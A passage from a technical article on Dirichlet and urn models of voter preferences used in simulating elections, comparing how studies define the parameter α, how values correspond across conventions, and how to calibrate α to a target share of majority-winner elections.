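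They list several other uses for simple models. Exact formulas are easy to check and can isolate the effect of one assumption. For instance, they argue that cycles are rarer under IAC than under IC because IAC introduces dependence between voters. They also propose comparing voting rules by how often they elect the Condorcet winner, and checking whether the comparisons hold under several assumptions. The check is needed because the Borda count beats plurality under IC but loses to it when α is small.

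Using real ballots still requires some assumptions. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley found in 2002 that small changes in how they reconstructed preferences from ballots or surveys could change which candidate had majority support. Plassmann and Tideman also had to decide how to count ballots that ranked only one candidate. They counted each as half a vote for each of the two rankings that begin with that candidate, which assumes that these voters would split evenly on second choice. Voters who did list a second choice often split much less evenly.

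Critics of IC have the stronger case when a paper uses it to estimate how often a rule fails, or compares rules under IC alone. Gehrlein and Lepelley have a good case when a paradox is rare under IC and there is an independent reason to think IC exaggerates its frequency. These positions are compatible, because a model that is useless for estimating a frequency can still give a useful upper limit on it.

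### Models that keep part of the family

Some researchers have kept parts of the Dirichlet or urn model and changed the rest. Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, proposes a "quasi-impartial" model for three candidates. In this model, every division of first choices is equally likely, and so is every split of each candidate's supporters between the two possible second choices.

In Morton's model, first choices behave as they would at α = 1/2 and second choices as they would at α = 1, so no symmetric Dirichlet distribution over the six rankings matches both. The model is the Dirichlet tree that Everest and colleagues recommend for audits, with three candidates, complete ballots and a weight of 1 on every branch. A Dirichlet tree can vary the competition for first place separately from agreement on second choices, but it still makes the second choices of different groups independent, unlike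 those in the Alaska elections.

Morton used the model to study elections in which the IRV winner would lose if some voters ranked that candidate higher. Such elections make up 2.1% of elections in the quasi-impartial model and 4.5% under IAC. A candidate with a majority of first choices can't lose this way, and only 25% of the quasi-impartial elections have no majority candidate, compared with 44% under IAC. Among elections without a majority candidate, the rates are 8.4% and 10.3%, so most of the difference comes from how often each model produces a majority.

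Morton considers the quasi-impartial model more realistic than IAC because it gives more weight to majority wins, but adds that the model's 25% share of elections without a first-choice majority may not be typical of IRV elections. In McCune and Wilson's collection, that share was 48.5% for elections with exactly three candidates and 65.9% overall, so Morton's change to the first choices moves the model further from those elections.

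Pritchard and Wilson modify the urn to model parliaments elected from many districts. A party with 55% of the national vote would win nearly every seat if the whole country were one well-mixed electorate, but not much more than 55% of the seats if the districts were independent. Real results usually fall in between.

Their solution is to give each district its own urn and link the urns through imitation. At each step, the program picks a district at random. With probability p it draws a ball from another district's urn, and otherwise from the district's own. It puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour to the chosen district's urn. When p is zero, the urns are independent. As p rises, the districts' results become more alike, so a party with a small national lead can win many of them.

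Pritchard and Wilson compared the model with the "cube law", an old rule of thumb for two-party elections which implies that, near an even split, each extra percentage point of the vote adds about three percentage points of the seats. In their simulations with 100 districts and one starting voter per party in each, the gain was 1.5 points at p = 0, 2.6 at p = 0.1 and 4.8 at p = 0.2. Starting with two voters per party raised these to 1.7, 2.9 and 5.3. The link between districts, p, therefore mattered much more than the starting weights, which play the role of α.

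They describe the two-party results at p = 0.1 as rather realistic-looking. This judgement concerns votes and seats, because the model covers only single-choice ballots. A version for ranked ballots would still treat all rankings as unrelated unless it also changed what voters copy from one another.

In *The impact of voters' preference diversity on the probability of some electoral outcomes*, Gehrlein, Moyouwou and Lepelley (2013) modify IAC to study how the number of groups of like-minded voters affects elections. They expected voting rules to cause fewer problems, such as failing to elect the Condorcet winner or being open to strategic voting, when there were fewer groups. A 1990 study by Felsenthal and colleagues had not supported this intuition, but the modified IAC results agreed with it much better.

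The symmetric Dirichlet model has no parameter that directly sets the number of groups. At any positive α, all six rankings have some supporters in a large enough electorate. Lowering α makes the groups more unequal and leaves fewer of substantial size. The same small α can produce an electorate with two equal groups or one with a single dominant group, although the first may be much harder for a voting rule to handle.

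## How should a value be chosen and compared across studies?

α = 0.5 can describe three different electorates. If α is the Dirichlet parameter attached to each ranking, one candidate has a majority of first choices in 75% of large three-candidate elections. If α is the number of copies that an urn gains after each draw, the figure is 34%. If α is that number divided by m!, the figure is 83%. Researchers have used the letter in all three ways, so anyone choosing a value or comparing two studies first needs to know which definition each study uses.

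### Three parameters called α

An urn that starts with one ball per ranking and gains c copies of the ball drawn after each draw is the Dirichlet model with α = 1/c. *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2021) instead uses α for the number of copies, so 0 is impartial culture (IC), 1 is impartial anonymous culture (IAC), and 10 is a model they call URN. Because they define α as a whole number, they have no setting between IC and IAC.

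*Drawing a Map of Elections* and the software package prefsampling use α for the number of copies as a fraction of m!. This α equals 1/A, where A is the total concentration. A larger α makes voters more alike in both urn conventions but less alike in the Dirichlet model.

| Model | Candidates | Dirichlet α per ranking | Copies per draw | Copies as a fraction of m! | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 3 or 8 | ∞ | 0 | 0 | ∞ |
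| IAC | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.167 | 6 |
| IAC | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.000025 | 40,320 |
| Urn value 0.05 | 3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Urn value 0.05 | 8 | 0.0005 | 2,016 | 0.05 | 20 |

An urn value of 0.05 means A = 20 for any number of candidates, so the correlation between two voters is always 1/21. But the corresponding Dirichlet α falls from 3.3 with three candidates, which is between IAC and IC, to about 0.0005 with eight, where voters are far more alike than under IAC.

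Fixing the number of copies is the same as fixing the Dirichlet α, so A rises and elections get closer as candidates are added. Ten copies per draw give A = 0.6 with three candidates, 12 with five and 362,880 with ten. Holliday and Pacuit compared URN with IC, IAC and another model in five-candidate elections, and found that their main results did not depend on IC. But at A = 12, only about 6% of large five-candidate elections have a majority candidate, so their urn settings produced few elections with a clear favourite. With three candidates, ten copies per draw would produce many such elections.

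### Dirichlet distributions over candidates

Some models apply the Dirichlet distribution to candidates instead of rankings. In VoteKit's candidate models, the program draws one vector of support for each bloc of voters, such as 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C, and generates all the bloc's ballots from it.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, each voter fills in a ballot from the top, choosing among the remaining candidates in proportion to their support. With the vector above, a voter who puts A first has a 75% chance of putting B second (0.3/0.4), and a voter who puts C first has a 67% chance of putting A second (0.6/0.9). Voters with different first choices therefore tend to agree about the other candidates, whereas in a Dirichlet model over rankings they agree only by chance.

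With a single bloc, both kinds of model approach IC as α goes to infinity and unanimity as α goes to zero, but they differ in between. In a large electorate, they give the same distribution of first choices when the ranking model's α is 1/(m − 1)! times the candidate model's. A candidate-model α of 2 therefore corresponds to a ranking-model α of 1 with three candidates and 1/60 with six.

This conversion works only for first choices, and only under Plackett-Luce. The Bradley-Terry model instead weights each complete ballot by comparing its candidates in pairs. Benade, Buck and colleagues give an example in *Ranked Choice Voting and Minority Representation*, where a candidate with 70% of a voter's support has about an 86% chance of coming first on that voter's ballot under this model.

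With two blocs of voters and two slates of candidates, VoteKit needs four values of α, one for each bloc's view of each slate. A cohesion parameter sets how much of a bloc's support goes to its own slate. If cohesion is 80% and the program divides that share 80–20 between the slate's two candidates, they receive 64% and 16% of the bloc's total support.

The DiDi model in prefsampling's *Dirichlet Distribution Models* draws a separate vector for every voter, who ranks the candidates by their number of points. The user gives each candidate a parameter that represents quality. Suppose two candidates have parameters 2 and 1. The first then comes top on 75% of ballots. Raising the parameters to 20 and 10 keeps the same ratio but puts the first candidate on top of 97% of ballots, because each voter's points are now usually close to a two-to-one split. A larger sum of parameters therefore makes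 voters agree more. (The documentation's formula for two candidates lacks the constant that makes the total probability 1. Without it, the 75% would come out as 37.5%.)

DiDi is the same as IC whenever all its parameters are equal, whatever their size. Exchanging the names of any two candidates then leaves the distribution of points unchanged, so every ranking is equally likely. Voters draw their points independently, so their rankings are also independent, as under IC. A study that varied the common parameter from 0.1 to 100 would find no difference apart from sampling error. According to prefsampling, Stanisław Szufa introduced the model out of curiosity, and no publication has referred to it.

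### A study that reverses the scale

The single transferable vote extends instant runoff voting (IRV) to elections with several seats. In *Simulating Single Transferable Voting for the Colorado House of Representatives*, Laird, Malmskog and colleagues (2026) used a VoteKit candidate model with Democratic and Republican blocs. They write that a strong candidate becomes more likely as α increases, and that support becomes more even as α approaches zero.

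The density they print implies the opposite. For two candidates at α = 2, it is 6x(1 − x), which is highest at an even split and zero when one candidate has all the support. VoteKit's documentation also associates large α with equal support.

Laird and colleagues took the values 1/2, 1 and 2 from the research group MGGG. They cite the group's study under its later title, *Ranked Choice Voting and Proportional Representation* (Benade, Buck and colleagues, 2021). The version with the earlier title correctly describes values below 1 as favouring a consensus candidate and values above 1 as favouring an even split. Its appendix and scenarios are consistent with this description. The scenarios use 1/2 where all voters rank a slate's candidates in the same order and 2 where they order them at random.

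One worked example, however, has the values of α the wrong way round. A bloc splits its support 0.64 to 0.16 between two candidates from its own slate, and 0.11 to 0.09 between two from the other slate. Benade and colleagues write that we would expect this if α were 2 for the uneven pair and 1/2 for the nearly even one, but the two splits together are almost twice as likely with the values swapped. This example may be the source of the reversal in the Colorado study.

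The reversal does not affect the main Colorado result, an average of 38.2 Democratic seats out of 65, because the final model sets every α to 1. It also does not affect the tests in which voters supported only their own party, since those results were proportional at every setting. But Laird and colleagues report that a party with a strong candidate can lose seats when the other party's support is evenly divided. If they represented the strong candidate with α = 2, as in their other tests, the party that lost seats was the one more likely to have evenly divided support. In their most extreme case, that party's voters were also less loyal to it, so α may explain only part of the loss.

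### Values in published work

The studies that put the Dirichlet distribution on rankings, directly or through an urn, can be compared by their total concentration. The last column of this table gives the median margin between two candidates in a large electorate.

| Study | Candidates | Published values | A | Median head-to-head margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCune and Wilson | 3 | 0.1 to 4 per ranking | 0.6 to 24 | 86 to 14 points |
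| McCune and Wilson, larger values | 3 | 10, 20 and 30 per ranking | 60 to 180 | 9 to 5 points |
| Holliday and Pacuit | 5 | 1 and 10 copies | 120 and 12 | 6 and 20 points |
| Original map of elections | 100 | 0.01 to 0.5 of m! | 100 to 2 | 7 to 50 points |

McCune and Wilson chose models that earlier researchers had used extensively, and increased α in steps of 0.1 up to 4. Over that range, the share of elections with a majority candidate falls from 96% to 14%, so it covers most kinds of three-candidate election. Holliday and Pacuit took their value of 10 copies from earlier studies.

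The original map of elections, which arranged simulated elections on a plane by similarity, used six urn values: 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, as listed in Guide to Experiments in COMSOC's *Drawing a Map of Elections in the Space of Statistical Cultures*. With 100 voters, an election contains on average about 70 different rankings at the lowest value and about eight at the highest. Sampling noise in such a small electorate also raises the median margin at 0.01 from 7 points to 10.

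With 100 candidates, an urn value of 0.05 corresponds to a Dirichlet parameter of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵⁷ per ranking. *Drawing a Map of Elections* leaves out IAC because it is nearly the same as IC with that many candidates. The paper says the right urn values are not completely clear, and it aims to cover a broad spectrum of elections.

MGGG applies its values of 1/2 and 2 to candidates, so they are not equivalent to the 1/2 and 2 in McCune and Wilson's simulations, which apply to rankings. With three candidates and one bloc of voters, Plackett-Luce with values applied to candidates produces a majority candidate in 88% of large elections at 1/2 and 56% at 2. When the values apply to rankings, the figures are 75% and 34%.

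Benade and colleagues had few American ranked ballots to learn from and worried that a model fitted closely to local data would not apply elsewhere, so they present several models and scenarios instead of a preferred one. Four parameters with two possible values each would give 16 combinations, and they selected four of these as plausible situations of interest. Their Electoral Reform Research Group brief for policymakers, *The Future is Proportional*, explains that a range of parameters gives a more complete picture of the possible outcomes.

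Laird and colleagues set α to 1 because they expected candidates' popularity to vary between districts, with clear favourites in some and equally popular candidates in others. This is a reasonable argument for drawing support at random, but the effect of α = 1 depends on the size of the slate. The leading candidate receives 75% of the slate's support on average when there are two candidates, but only 37% when there are seven. Since the number of candidates in their model depends on a party's expected seats, the leading candidate of the smaller party in a district will usually have a larger share of their slate's support.

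### Solving for a target

Researchers studying a particular kind of election can choose the α that reproduces a measurable feature of those elections. For research on IRV, the share of elections with a majority candidate is a natural feature to match, because many of IRV's failures are impossible when a candidate has a majority.

Suppose the target is a majority candidate in 60% of three-candidate elections. From the formula for first-choice shares, α must satisfy

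3 × P(Beta(2α, 4α) > 1/2) = 0.6.

The left side is 75% at α = 0.5 and 56% at α = 1, so the solution lies between these two values of α. The midpoint, 0.75, gives 65%, and the next midpoint, 0.875, gives 60.3%. A few more steps give α ≈ 0.88, or A ≈ 5.3. In an urn model, this means about 1.13 copies added per draw, or 0.19 as a fraction of m!.

The target usually comes from a limited number of real elections. If 60 of 100 independent elections had a majority candidate, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such elections would run from about 50% to 70%. The simulations should cover the corresponding range of α, from 1.22 down to 0.61.

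The next table shows how much two paradoxes vary over this range. The Condorcet figures are for large electorates, and the reinforcement figures are interpolated from McCune and Wilson's simulations. "No majority" means elections without a majority candidate.

| Majority target | α | A | Condorcet paradox, all elections | Condorcet paradox, no majority | Reinforcement paradox, all elections | Reinforcement paradox, no majority |
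|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 3.7 | 5% | 17% | 15% | 51% |
| 60% | 0.88 | 5.3 | 6% | 15% | 22% | 55% |
| 50% | 1.22 | 7.3 | 7% | 13% | 29% | 58% |

Between the first row and the last, the reinforcement paradox nearly doubles in frequency among all elections but rises by only about a seventh among those without a majority candidate. The Condorcet paradox becomes more common among all elections but rarer among those without a majority candidate. Reporting only one of the two rates could mislead readers about how α affects a paradox, so papers should report both, as McCune and Wilson do.

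After adding a fourth candidate, a researcher can hold either the majority rate or the head-to-head margins constant, but not both. For 60% of elections to have a majority candidate, A must fall to about 3.0 (α ≈ 0.13), which raises the median head-to-head margin from about 30 points to 40. Keeping A at 5.3 preserves the margins, but only about 40% of elections then have a majority candidate. Researchers studying first-round majorities should therefore solve for α again, while those studying head-to-head results should keep A fixed.

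Matching one feature does not make the others realistic, because the model still treats the rankings as unrelated labels. A value chosen this way is useful for comparing voting rules under similar conditions, but it is not enough on its own to predict how often a rule will fail.

Readers can compare a study's results with those of other studies only if the study reports the number of candidates, the number of voters, α and A, and states whether the Dirichlet distribution applies to rankings or candidates. Generating a few elections at each end of the range before the full simulation also helps. If the smallest Dirichlet α does not produce landslides, the software probably uses a different convention.
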